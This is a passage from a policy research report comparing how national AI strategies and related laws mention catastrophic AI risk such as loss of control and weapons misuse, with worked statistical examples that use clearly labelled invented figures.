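| Canada | 5.3 | 2.0 | 0 | Guide to a proposed AI law, web page on the national strategy |
| United States | 5.2 | 3.0 | 0.2 | Two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI |
| India | 2.4 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2018 national strategy, data protection and internet laws |
| Japan | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.1 | Interim report of a government council, an AI bill |
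| South Africa | 1.7 | 2.0 | 5.3 | National policy framework, African Union strategy |
| Norway | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2020 national strategy |
| China | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | Rules on generative AI and algorithms |

None of the ten keywords is specific to catastrophic risk. The word "risk" appears about nine times per 1,000 words in both the EU AI Act and the Australian documents, but the Act uses "high-risk" as a legal category for systems such as software that screens job applicants. Australia's high figure may have a similar cause, since its government was consulting on rules for AI in high-risk settings. Norway's low figure could mean that its government worried less, or just that a national strategy covering research and skills has fewer reasons to repeat the word than a safety standard does.

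Some of the counts are also very small. The Chinese frequencies are all close to multiples of 0.046%, which suggests a text of about 2,150 words in which "risk" appears once. One more use of the word would have doubled that figure. The list of documents links to four sets of Chinese rules, but the researchers probably counted the words of only one.

The finding on AGI is more relevant, but Koundouri and colleagues state it in two ways. They write in their summary that the documents do not address AGI, and in their conclusions that the term does not appear in any of the official laws they examined. The second claim is narrower, because a government can discuss the idea under another name, such as "strong AI", "general AI" or "human-level AI". AGI is not one of the ten keywords, and the paper does not describe how the researchers searched for it or which synonyms they tried. India's 2018 strategy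 and Russia's strategy are worth checking first, because "strong AI" was a common term when governments began writing about AI.

The document list also limits what the finding can show. It includes a national strategy, or something close to one, for only six of the 11 countries (Canada, India, Norway, Russia, South Africa and the UK). India's entries include the Information Technology Act of 2000, which is too old to be expected to mention AGI. The American memoranda are instructions to agencies on managing and buying AI for their own work. The list represents Japan's AI bill with a newspaper report and a law firm's article, and India's proposed Digital India Act with a page on a site for civil service exam candidates. A term's absence from such sources is weak evidence that the bills omit it.

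Koundouri and colleagues suggest that lawmakers may regard existing laws as adequate for AGI, or may think special laws will be needed only once it exists. Either is possible, but the choice of documents alone explains much of the result. Whether a document mentions AGI is also an imperfect sign of whether it discusses catastrophic risk. A government could write at length about AI-assisted bioweapons without using the term, or promise to lead the world in AGI without mentioning any danger.

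Even if a full check confirmed the finding, the finding would cover only one term in a mixed set of documents up to April 2025. The paper ends on a hopeful note about legislation keeping pace with AGI, partly because the number of academic articles on AI law was growing faster than the number on AGI. That growth reflects what academics were writing about and doesn't show that officials were reading the articles or putting their ideas into strategies.

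### A thousand documents in the AGORA collection

The MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's CSET studied many more documents. They used documents from Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026), which provides summaries and texts of laws, regulations, standards and other documents. A language model rated each document against the Initiative's catalogue of AI risks. The two groups ran a pilot in October 2025 and published an update in April 2026.

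After the six-document test described earlier, the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the collection. In the update, they rated coverage as none, minimal or good and rewrote the model's instructions to make it less overconfident, according to a summary of CSET's work with MIT. The rankings changed little between the original analysis and the update.

| | October 2025 pilot | April 2026 update |
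|---|---|---|
| Documents | More than 950 | More than 1,000 |
| Most covered risks | Governance failure, security of AI systems, lack of transparency | The same three, plus lack of capability or robustness, and loss of privacy |
| Least covered risks | AI welfare and rights, risks from interacting AI systems, economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | The same three, plus centralisation of power, and environmental harm |

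None of the most covered risks is specifically catastrophic. Security of AI systems, for example, is mainly about attacks on the AI itself, such as stealing a model or tricking it with hidden instructions. Using AI to attack a power grid would belong in a different category. Lack of robustness covers failures ranging from a faulty medical scanner to a self-driving car that misreads a road sign.

Three other categories in the catalogue are closer to catastrophic risk: AI with dangerous capabilities, AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, and the use of AI for cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's written findings give no figures for these, because they list only the top five and bottom five risks and leave the rest to an interactive chart. None of the three is on either list, so more documents must cover them than cover environmental harm or the centralisation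 of power, and fewer than cover privacy or transparency. That ranking alone doesn't show whether they are covered in 5% of the documents or 40%.

Readers can get the counts from the chart, which has filters for jurisdiction, legal status and other features. The ready-made examples include only documents with good coverage, which suits a study of depth. Measuring the share of documents that mention a topic would mean including those with minimal coverage too. One of the examples selects enacted documents that mention a compute threshold, a rule that applies to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. That would be a reasonable place to start looking for content on frontier safety.

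The results mainly describe the United States, because most AGORA documents are American, written in English and proposed at the federal level. Many never became law. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns against treating the pattern as representative of AI governance worldwide. National security was among the three most covered sectors in the pilot, although it is uncommon in national AI strategies. American legislators apparently address security in the kinds of documents AGORA collects, so the collection may contain more about weapons than national strategies do.

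The other main weakness is that the classifier tends to find risks in general language about governance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, an earlier version of the findings, notes that the model misunderstood "governance failure", so that category's high rank was unreliable. The category is still near the top in the April 2026 findings, which warn about the bias in general but omit the specific note. If the model wrongly marked 2% of the documents as covering weapons or mass harm, that would add about 20 false mentions, perhaps as many as the real ones.

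The researchers also explain the rankings differently in the two versions. In the earlier one, they took the emphasis on security and robustness as a sign that legislators were willing to devote attention and resources to model safety. In the newer one, they are more cautious and suggest that some topics may rank higher because people have discussed them in policy debates for longer, because technical and legal tools for them already exist, or because they fit concepts that regulators know. All three explanations fit privacy, but none fits loss of control very well.

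The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* came out while a full validation study was still under way, and it describes its patterns as indicative. AGORA includes the texts, so other researchers could check the relevant categories by reading every document that the model marked as covering dangerous capabilities or weapons. They would learn a good deal about American bills, but they would need a separate collection for national AI strategies.

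### Scores for depth, and the African strategies

*Most AI governance doesn't govern* covered fewer documents but rated how well each one deals with 29 kinds of risk. On the post's scale from 0 (no mention) to 3 (provisions with enforcement), the 21 laws, company policies and other documents averaged 0.64. Alignment and control, the category closest to loss of control, had the highest published average, at 1.04. Security and conflict averaged 0.73, and long-term or existential risk averaged 0.67.

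Catastrophic risks therefore scored no lower than most other risks in this set, and economic and societal risks scored lower. But very different coverage can produce the same average. An average score of 1 could mean that all 21 documents mention a risk in passing, or that seven have enforceable provisions on it and the other 14 ignore it. The mention rate would be high only in the first case.

Company policies probably raise the average for alignment and control. According to the post, coverage of frontier risks was strongest in the rules that companies write for themselves, so the government documents alone would presumably score lower. The category averages also hide gaps, since eleven of the 29 kinds of risk had almost no coverage in any document. One of these was monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training while pursuing other goals. Plans for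 coordinating governments in a crisis and protocols for autonomous escalation were also almost entirely missing.

One person assigned the scores, with no second coder to measure agreement. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the distribution of scores given earlier averages 0.56, not 0.64. The higher figure is most likely an average of category averages, in which a category with two kinds of risk counts as much as one with six. The difference is too small to change the main finding, but it is a reason not to read much into the gap between 0.73 and 0.67.

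Iluobe and Selvan's review of African policies covers strategies and similar policy frameworks, the documents that matter most for a mention rate. Its category of "structural" safety is close to loss of control. But Iluobe and Selvan rated only the emphasis on safety as a whole, and they do not report how many governments mentioned structural safety.

The review's ratings don't show how many of the 13 countries mention catastrophic risk in their strategies. Nigeria, for instance, got a high rating for its emphasis on safety, yet Schwab and colleagues found only one Nigerian document that met their conditions, a bill that parliament had not passed by July 2026. The two results are compatible because the rating covers every kind of safety. The safety passages were overwhelmingly about existing systems, so catastrophic risk is probably a minor subject in the 13 countries' strategies.

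### Results for strategies and results for other documents

Of the five studies, only the African review deals mainly with national strategies and policy frameworks. In the study of 20 jurisdictions, 56 of the 382 provisions are government commitments in strategies or action plans. The table lists the documents each study covered and its most relevant result on catastrophic risk.

| Study | Strategies | Laws and other documents | Closest result on catastrophic risk |
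|---|---|---|---|
| Schwab and colleagues | Some | Mostly laws, bills and guidance | 11 risk assessment provisions on loss of control and 11 on CBRN weapons; at least six of 20 jurisdictions have a provision on one or the other |
| Koundouri and colleagues | For six of 11 countries | Laws, bills, memoranda, standards | No mention of AGI reported; no count of catastrophic-risk terms |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative and CSET | Few | Mostly proposed US federal documents | Dangerous capabilities, conflicting goals, and weapons or mass harm all rank between the five most and five least covered risks |
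| *Most AI governance doesn't govern* | Not reported separately | Laws, company policies and others | Average depth of 1.04 out of 3 for alignment and control, and 0.67 for long-term or existential risk |
| Iluobe and Selvan | Mostly, from 13 African countries and the African Union | Speeches, press releases and public statements | Safety passages overwhelmingly about existing systems; no count for structural risks |

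## How the content differs by country and by year

The five studies in the previous section give totals for groups of documents, and none follows a government from an early strategy to a later one. Close reading can do this for a few countries. British ministers wrote about catastrophic risk in 2021, but the 2025 national plan omits it. The US government named chemical, biological and nuclear weapons in its 2025 plan. Chinese planners wrote far more about managing AI risks in 2026 than in their previous five-year plan, but did not name any catastrophe.

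These countries all have large AI industries, so we can't generalize from their documents to the 90 or so other national strategies. But the documents show what can happen to a passage on catastrophic risk when a government revises its plans, and they rule out some simple explanations of why governments differ.

### Britain in 2021 and 2025

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* came out in September 2021, fourteen months before the release of ChatGPT. Its three main parts cover investment in skills, data and computing power; the spread of AI through the economy; and regulation. Near the end, in a section on "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", the government says it takes the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Earlier, it concedes that AGI may seem like science fiction, but adds that concern about non-aligned systems is not limited to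 the fringes of the field.

Two of the ten actions in the chapter on regulation follow from this. The first was for officials to coordinate the assessment of long-term AI safety across government. The second was for them to work with national security bodies, defence and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The summary at the front of the strategy softens "prevent" to "mitigate" and puts the second action in the slowest of three timetables, for the next 12 months and beyond. Neither the chapter nor the summary gives a budget for it.

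This is a depth of 2 on the scale described earlier, because the government commits to an action on the risk it names. The type of risk is harder to classify. "Non-aligned" implies a system with aims that differ from people's, but the government did not write that people would be unable to correct the system or shut it down. A strict coder would therefore choose "other catastrophic risk" over "loss of control". The section also mentions sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, but doesn't give their scale, so this probably wouldn't qualify as catastrophic misuse. Britain counts towards the mention rate under either code, but two coders could easily classify the risk differently.

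A new government commissioned the technology investor Matt Clifford to write the UK's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), with the aim of raising economic growth through AI. Its 50 recommendations include continuing to expand the AI Safety Institute and quickly clarifying how the government will regulate frontier models. Clifford also writes that the government must protect citizens from "the most significant risks presented by AI", but he never specifies them. The plan contains nothing about AGI, loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. When Clifford compares two risks, he judges the greater to be that Britain will invest and prepare too little.

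The plan therefore gets a 2 for frontier safety and a 0 for every kind of catastrophic risk. A researcher who used only the latest document for each country would not count Britain among the countries that address catastrophic risk. The omission can't be due to ignorance, since Clifford had been the prime minister's representative for the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

Britain's place in the count depends on whether the researcher treats an independent adviser's report as a government strategy, and whether the 2021 strategy still stands alongside it. Ministers presented the adviser's report to Parliament and adopted its recommendations as their own commitments, which supports counting it. Their progress report, the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), lists 38 of the 50 as met. The 2021 strategy could be counted too, because ministers called it a ten-year plan.

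The progress report also shows how much a strategy's wording can differ from the government's work. Over five years, the government wrote less about the disasters it feared but committed much more money to work that might prevent them. Ministers report £240 million for the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 researchers and has tested 30 frontier models. They also mention its international project on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Frontier safety reaches a depth of 3 because it has a stated budget, but the ministers still name no catastrophe.

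### The United States in 2025

Weapons get far more attention in the US Government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025). The government warns that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks, such as cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, is to evaluate frontier systems with the companies that build them. This is partly because American companies lead in AI, so the government expects the dangers in their models to be a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

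In a separate section on biosecurity, the government writes that AI could open new ways for malicious actors to make harmful pathogens. Making a pathogen from scratch requires synthetic DNA or RNA, which specialist companies produce to order. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen the ordered sequences and verify their customers. The government wants mechanisms to enforce this rule, because suppliers and laboratories could otherwise just attest that they comply. It also wants suppliers to share data so that they can spot fraudulent customers.

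Both passages count as catastrophic misuse with a depth of 2. The screening rule is the most concrete measure against a catastrophe in any of these documents, and it would score 3 if an agency made it binding.

Loss of control is harder to classify. The government acknowledges that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and proposes a research programme on "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand attempts to trick it. A word search for "control" would flag this passage, but the stated reason for the programme is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. The passage does not describe people losing the ability to stop a system, so it fits frontier safety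 better than loss of control. Researchers with a looser codebook could reasonably disagree, since the same research would help with both problems.

One of the plan's recommended actions, on building and updating national security evaluations of AI, appears word for word in both the frontier and biosecurity sections, so a count of passages would include it twice. AGORA's copy of the plan starts with the first group of policies and leaves out the official text's introduction about a race for global dominance in AI. CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, reproduces part of that introduction. Anyone who relied on AGORA's copy would miss a risk that a government mentioned only in such an introduction.

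The plan also shows which risks remained in policy after a change of government. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* points out that the commitment to test frontier models resembles a provision in the National Security Memorandum on AI, which President Biden issued in October 2024. Before releasing the plan, the Trump administration had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI. The plan also tells the federal standards agency to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks, but it still covers weapons and cyberattacks. A researcher who counted all mentions of AI risk together might see a sharp fall between the two administrations and miss that mentions of catastrophic risk had barely changed.

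### China in 2017 and 2026

China's State Council published its main AI strategy in July 2017 (translated into English by Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, in *Full Translation*). The council lists effects on employment, law, privacy and international relations among the uncertainties of AI, and promises the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". China was to be able to assess and control AI security by 2025. Officials were to focus on employment in the near term and on social ethics in the long term.

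None of these passages describes a catastrophe. "Controllable" applies to the development of AI as a whole, and the council doesn't raise the possibility of a system that escapes control. It comes closest when it names "robot alienation" as a common international problem that deserves more study. In English the phrase could mean robots that turn against people, or people who feel estranged in a world of machines. A coder would need help from someone who reads Chinese and knows how officials used the term at the time.

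The most important Chinese document of 2026 is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy for the whole economy until 2030. Faveri and Bhasin's rule would exclude it because it isn't strictly about AI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an article in a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, goes through all 30 of the plan's mentions of AI. The previous plan referred only briefly to AI safety technology. The new one covers algorithm registration, security assessments, laws and ethical guidelines, and calls for risk management throughout an AI system's life, including monitoring, early warning and emergency response. But the article finds only three concrete examples of harm in the plan: data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy.

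The newsletter's comparison of one five-year plan with another shows a large increase in this material. But the State Council had already called for an early warning mechanism and for ways to handle emergencies in complex AI scenarios in its 2017 AI plan (translated by Creemers and colleagues). The ideas had moved from a specialised plan into the country's most authoritative planning document, which suggests they had gained importance, although officials had not become more specific about the dangers.

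The plan also shows how translation can affect a count. In Euclera's English version, China will explore "pathways towards general AI" and build a system for "security monitoring". The *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* newsletter translates the same phrases with "AGI" and "safety monitoring". It explains that the Chinese term for general AI can be read as "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence", and need not carry the associations that AGI has in English. A search for "AGI" would therefore find the passage only in the newsletter's translation. The passage isn't a mention of risk in either version, because the planners present general AI as something to pursue.

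Chinese officials were clearly aware of the idea of losing control of AI. The newsletter reports that during the same annual political meetings, the industry minister said AI must remain under people's control. Qi Xiangdong, a delegate and the chairman of a cybersecurity company, warned that AI could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Neither statement is in the plan. China Policy's *Beijing's national security strategy during the 15th 5-year plan* lists AI and biology among ten newly designated areas of security. A coder should therefore read the security chapters of such a plan as well as the digital ones, though naming AI as a security area is not a mention of catastrophe.

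### Three periods compared

The table applies the codebook to these documents and to Canada's *AI for All*. The depth scores come from the readings above, and another coder might score some documents differently.

| Document | Closest passage | Code and depth | Counts as a mention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, July 2017 | "Safe, reliable, and controllable" AI | None, 0 | No |
| UK, September 2021 | Non-aligned AGI and the prevention of catastrophic risks | Other catastrophic risk, 2; frontier safety, 2 | Yes |
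| UK, January 2025 | Growth of the AI Safety Institute and clarity on regulation | Frontier safety, 2 | No |
| US, July 2025 | Tests for weapons and cyber risks, screening of DNA orders | Catastrophic misuse, 2; frontier safety, 2 | Yes |
| UK, January 2026 | £240 million for the AI Security Institute | Frontier safety, 3 | No |
| China, March 2026 | Risk management through an AI system's life | None, 0 | No |
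| Canada, 2026 | Threats from advanced AI, and money for the safety institute | Frontier safety, 3 | No |

The British strategy appears to have been unusual in expressing such fears before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Bucher and colleagues quoted nothing comparable from European strategies up to early 2020. The British passage is also abstract, because officials were discussing a kind of AI that did not yet exist and their first step was to work out how to assess it.

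The second period runs from that release through the safety summits in Britain in November 2023 and South Korea in May 2024. During this period, governments began to use the language of frontier safety in official texts, as in Singapore's 2023 commitment to test frontier models and the 2024 revision of the OECD's AI Principles. Neither would count by itself as a mention of catastrophic risk.

By 2025 and 2026, three of the four governments in the table had made commitments on frontier safety, two of them with funding. Only the US government named a catastrophic danger. It listed specific weapons, gave a body responsibility for testing and included a screening rule for suppliers, which made it more specific than the British government had been in 2021. These documents offer some evidence that mentions became more specific, but none that they became more frequent. Of the four governments, only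 Britain's appears to have dropped its mention when it revised its strategy.

The kind of danger described also changed, from AI with aims of its own to people using AI to build weapons or attack computer systems. One likely reason is that misuse is an easier subject for a government that wants to announce a practical measure. A testing body can already check whether a model gives useful help with a pathogen, but a test for "non-aligned AGI" is much harder to design.

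This change in vocabulary can create an apparent trend by itself. A researcher in 2026 might search for the now-common terms "frontier AI", "loss of control" and "CBRN". The search would miss the UK Government's 2021 warning about non-aligned AGI but match "CBRNE", the American variant of "CBRN", in the 2025 plan. The count would rise from zero to one, even though there is one mention in each year under the codebook. To avoid this, the researcher should draw search terms from documents of every period and read some early strategies in full as a check.

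### Separating rewriting from new countries

The share of national AI strategies that mention catastrophic risk can rise because governments changed their minds or because the count includes different governments. In an invented example, 2 of 40 strategies (5%) mention it in 2021, and 11 of 70 (15.7%) do in 2026. The rate has more than tripled, but these totals alone don't show whether any government has become more concerned.

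The researcher then splits the 70 countries into two groups. Of the 40 countries that already had a strategy in 2021, 8 now mention catastrophic risk, which is 20%. Of the 30 newcomers, 3 do, which is 10%. The change in the overall rate has two parts:

change = change among the original countries + newcomers' share of all countries × (newcomers' rate − original countries' 2026 rate)

The original countries' rate rose by 15 percentage points, from 5% to 20%. The newcomers make up 30 of the 70 countries (43%), and their rate is 10 points lower than the original countries' rate, so they reduce the overall rate by 0.43 × 10 = 4.3 points. The overall rate therefore rose by 15 − 4.3 = 10.7 points, from 5% to 15.7%.

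The number of countries with a mention rose from 2 to 11, and newcomers accounted for three of the additional nine. Newcomers thus added to the count even though they held down the rate, so writers should say which of the two they are explaining.

The totals alone can't reveal the split. In the table, three invented histories all lead from 2 of 40 to 11 of 70.

| History | Original 40 with a mention in 2026 | 30 newcomers with a mention | Effect of original countries | Effect of newcomers |
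|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 8 (20%) | 3 (10%) | +15 points | −4.3 points |
| Original countries' total stays the same | 2 (5%) | 9 (30%) | 0 | +10.7 points |
| No newcomer mentions it | 11 (27.5%) | 0 | +22.5 points | −11.8 points |

If the second row were true, governments with established strategies would have shown no net change, and the whole increase would come from countries writing their first strategy. Someone trying to persuade governments would draw opposite lessons from the second and third rows.

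The share of strategies that mention catastrophic risk can also fall because countries publish their first strategies without mentioning it, even if no government has lost interest. By Faveri and Bhasin's count, nearly half of the 95 countries with a strategy at the end of 2025 had none five years earlier. If 5 of the original 49 mentioned catastrophic risk and continued to do so, and no other country began to, the share would drop from 10% to 5%.

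Even within a stable group of countries, some may add a mention of catastrophic risk while others drop one. In the main example, the number of original countries with a mention rose from 2 to 8. The first two may have kept their passages while six others added one, or both may have dropped theirs, as Britain seems to have done, while eight others added one. The second case is weaker evidence of a real shift. If each switch were equally likely to go either way, six switches would all go in the same direction about 3% of the time, while ten switches would split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time.

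The totals also include old documents. A strategy published in 2019 and never replaced still counts in the 2026 total, even though it was written before ChatGPT. Counting only the strategies published in each year would avoid this, but those numbers are small. If one of four new strategies mentions catastrophic risk in one year and two of twelve do in the next, the rate falls from 25% to 17% even though the number of strategies mentioning it doubles. Longer periods, such as the three used above, give steadier figures. For the original countries, the best evidence is a side-by-side list of each government's old and new documents, marked "kept", "added", "dropped" or "never mentioned", with unrevised documents listed separately.

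### What might explain the differences

The presence of companies building frontier models does not fully explain which governments write about catastrophic risk. The United States has such companies, and its government writes about the subject. China has them too, but its planners named no catastrophic risk in 2026. Britain mentioned the subject in 2021 but not in 2025, although Google DeepMind had its headquarters in London throughout.

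It isn't clear whether to classify Britain as having a frontier developer, because Google DeepMind is based there but American-owned. Schwab and colleagues included Britain in their sample of jurisdictions without a frontier developer, while the UK Government's 2025 plan lists DeepMind among the country's leading frontier companies.

One such decision can change a result when only a few countries have frontier developers. Suppose that 5 of the 70 countries in the invented example have one, and that 3 of those 5 mention catastrophic risk, compared with 8 of the other 65. If there were no real connection, 3 or more of the 11 mentions would fall among those 5 countries only about 2.5% of the time, which many researchers would accept as evidence of a link. If a second coder decides that one of the three passages is too vague to count, the comparison becomes 2 of 5 against 8 of 65. The probability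 that 2 or more of the 10 remaining mentions would fall among those 5 countries by chance is about 15%, which is too high to count as evidence by the same standard.

Taking part in the safety summits is a weaker explanation. All four governments in the table attended the 2023 summit, so attendance can't explain the differences between their documents. Britain hosted it and then published a plan that doesn't mention catastrophic risk. The summits may still have influenced what governments wrote about frontier safety, since several set up testing bodies around that time. But the hosts chose which governments to invite partly based on how active they already were in AI, so even if participants mentioned catastrophic risk more often, that wouldn't show that the summits were the cause.

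The effect of national income is hard to separate from that of other factors. Richer countries are more likely to have AI companies and specialist officials, to have published a strategy early, and to have attended a summit. Poorer countries' governments may also have more urgent subjects to cover in a short document. None of this explains the change in Britain, which was rich in both years.

The date of a strategy does not by itself explain whether it mentions catastrophic risk. The earliest mention in the table is from before ChatGPT, and four of the five documents from 2025 and 2026 have none. Officials writing later have more to cover, because AI systems in 2026 can do things that governments in 2017 had little reason to plan for, but they still decide whether to cover it in a national strategy.

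The purpose of the document may matter more than any of these. The UK Government's 2021 strategy was a broad ten-year plan with a chapter on regulation, while ministers commissioned the 2025 plan to find economic opportunities. The American plan covers weapons under national security, a subject that many governments leave to other documents. This explanation fits all the cases in the table reasonably well, but that isn't strong support, because it came from reading those cases. To test it on other strategies, coders could record each document's stated purpose and whether it has a security chapter before they look for passages on catastrophic risk.

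Even a full count would give limited help in testing the four explanations. A common rule of thumb for statistical models that test several explanations together is to have about ten positive cases for each one. With 11 mentions among 70 countries, a researcher could test one explanation with some confidence, but not four. Testing them separately doesn't solve the problem, because if none had a real effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 19% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold.

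In the main example, the mention rate is 20% among the original countries and 10% among newcomers. If the 11 mentions were scattered at random over the 70 countries, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in three. If the 70 strategies are all that exist, the gap accurately describes them, but it is still weak evidence that being a newcomer makes a government less likely to raise the subject. Officials also borrow from each other's strategies, so the 70 strategies are not fully independent evidence.

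Comparing a government's earlier and later strategies avoids some of these difficulties, because a country's income and AI industry usually change slowly. Singapore's 2019 and 2023 strategies and Egypt's first and second strategies are suitable pairs. New Zealand's 2025 strategy and the African Union's 2024 continental strategy could help separate the effect of date from that of industry. Their writers could draw on the public debate that followed ChatGPT's release but had no major frontier developer at home, so passages on catastrophic risk in both would suggest that the date of writing matters more than the presence of an industry. Iluobe and Selvan's review gives some reason to expect that the African Union's strategy contains little about catastrophic risk.

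## What a mention or a silence shows about a government

A low mention rate shows only that few governments wrote about catastrophic risk in one kind of document. To conclude that governments neglect the risk, one must also claim that they do little about it elsewhere and that they should do more. Researchers can check the first claim against budgets, laws and institutions. The second depends on how serious the risk is, whether a particular government could reduce it, and what else that government has to deal with.

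### National AI plans as signals

Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* compares a government publishing an AI plan to someone selling a used car. If the seller calls the car reliable but asks far too little for it, the low price suggests that something may be wrong. A refusal to provide a warranty also gives the buyer reason to doubt the seller's claim.

The article sorts the signals in national plans by whether the government meant to send them and whether they are true. An accurate figure for government spending on medical AI research is a deliberate, true signal. A government that plans to spend heavily on infrastructure may unintentionally reveal that its infrastructure is poor. If a government promises to use AI for public services but intends to use it for warfare, the signal is deliberate and false. Officials can also mislead readers by accident, for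 example by announcing that AI systems will use anonymised public data and then failing to anonymise it.

If a strategy has a paragraph on loss of control but no money, staff or law to deal with it, any of the four kinds of signal could explain the paragraph.

| Kind of signal | What may lie behind the paragraph | Evidence that would support this |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, true | Ministers are worried and expect to pay for a response later | A funded programme or new body within a few years |
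| Inadvertent, true | A promise to study the risk reveals that no official works on it yet | No earlier work in any ministry |
| Deliberate, untrue | Ministers want to look responsible before a summit and plan to do nothing | No follow-up, or opposition to similar measures elsewhere |
| Inadvertent, untrue | Officials copied the paragraph from another country's strategy, and nobody noticed that it implied a commitment | Nearly identical wording in an older document |

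Spending is a credible sign that a government takes a risk seriously, because a government that doesn't has little reason to spend on it. Britain seems to have given this sign, since £240 million for the AI Security Institute followed the unfunded passage in its 2021 strategy. But the release of ChatGPT, a safety summit and a change of government came in between, so the later spending doesn't prove that the ministers of 2021 meant what they wrote.

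The Brookings analysts compared the plans with conditions in each country to judge whether signals were true. They found that conditions supported what governments wrote about research and data, but not what democratic governments wrote about improving public services. The same check is harder for catastrophic risk because some of the relevant work is secret.

A government's intentions are even harder to judge. Brookings classes ethics and governance as inadvertent signals because its analysts found them in countries' circumstances and not in the plans. However, Faveri and Bhasin found support for ethical AI in 68 of 74 strategies. A researcher should therefore record what a government wrote and what it did, and treat any claim about its motives as a guess.

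### How much a silence reveals

When a strategy doesn't mention catastrophic risk, there is no statement to check, but the silence can still be informative about the government. How informative it is depends on how often governments that work on the risk leave it out of their strategies. The figures in this table are invented and extend the earlier example, in which 12 of 70 strategies mention the risk.

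| | Government acts on the risk | Government takes no action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy mentions the risk | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Strategy doesn't mention it | 12 | 46 | 58 |
| Total | 20 | 50 | 70 |

Of the 70 governments, 20 (29%) act on the risk. The share is 67% among those that mention it (8 of 12) and 21% among those that don't (12 of 58). A mention therefore more than doubles the chance that a government is acting, while silence lowers it by only 8 percentage points. Someone who treated every silence as inaction would be wrong about 12 governments, and would overlook the 4 that mention the risk but don't act on it.

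If 18 of the 20 active governments mentioned the risk instead, only 2 of the 48 silent governments (4%) would be active, and silence would be strong evidence of inaction. The strength of that evidence therefore depends mainly on the share of active governments that leave the subject out. No study described here estimates that share, but it is easy to find governments that have acted on advanced AI without naming a catastrophe in their latest strategy.

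### Action outside national strategies

At the 2023 summit in Britain, governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. Of the 40 countries in *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, 2025), 23 signed it. Signing a negotiated text takes a government little effort, so it is weak evidence of concern. But it means that many governments have endorsed the idea of catastrophic AI risk, whether or not their own strategies mention it.

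Safety institutes are stronger evidence because they need staff and money. By February 2025, nine of the 40 countries, along with the EU, had set up or designated an institution for AI safety, but their tasks differ. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, criminal misuse and autonomous systems (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*). The index's source for Argentina's AI Unit for Security is a government announcement about tools against cybercrime. The index counts both as safety institutions, but only the British one clearly works on catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

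The index's figures for laws and policies need the same care. It found governance instruments related to AI safety in 17 of the 40 countries, but most of the laws were about cybersecurity and information security.

President Biden's October 2024 memorandum directed the US safety institute to test at least two models to see whether they could aid cyberattacks, speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons, or carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, according to Wccftech's *Biden Admin Releases Sweeping Set Of Actions To Protect AI Misuse*. These tests cover misuse and at least part of what people mean by loss of control. A memorandum on national security is not a national AI strategy, so it wouldn't affect the mention rate.

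The Trump administration's measures of 2026 are less explicit. In June the president signed an order under which developers can voluntarily give the government early access to their most advanced models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) justifies the order by citing cyber and national security, including attacks by adversaries on critical systems. Under the codebook described earlier, this counts as frontier safety. It would count as catastrophic misuse only if the text described attacks on a very large scale.

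OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord calls for the companies to set up "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outsiders and independent supervision at board level. The accord also refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Basu mentions nothing in it about weapons or loss of control, but quotes Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, in which the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The accord is therefore evidence of frontier safety work, and most of the promises in it come from companies.

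On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. Researchers who search for "superintelligence" to find mentions of catastrophic risk will have to stop doing so for American documents, because a notice about an AI tool for processing tax forms could now match.

China's 2026 five-year plan doesn't name a catastrophe, but some influential people in Chinese AI policy are worried about one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) studied CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes, and found that it gives more prominence to experts who appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks. Carnegie adds that a speech by President Xi Jinping suggests the group may be influencing the leadership. This is indirect evidence about policy, since experts can have a president's attention without their concerns leading to a law or funding.

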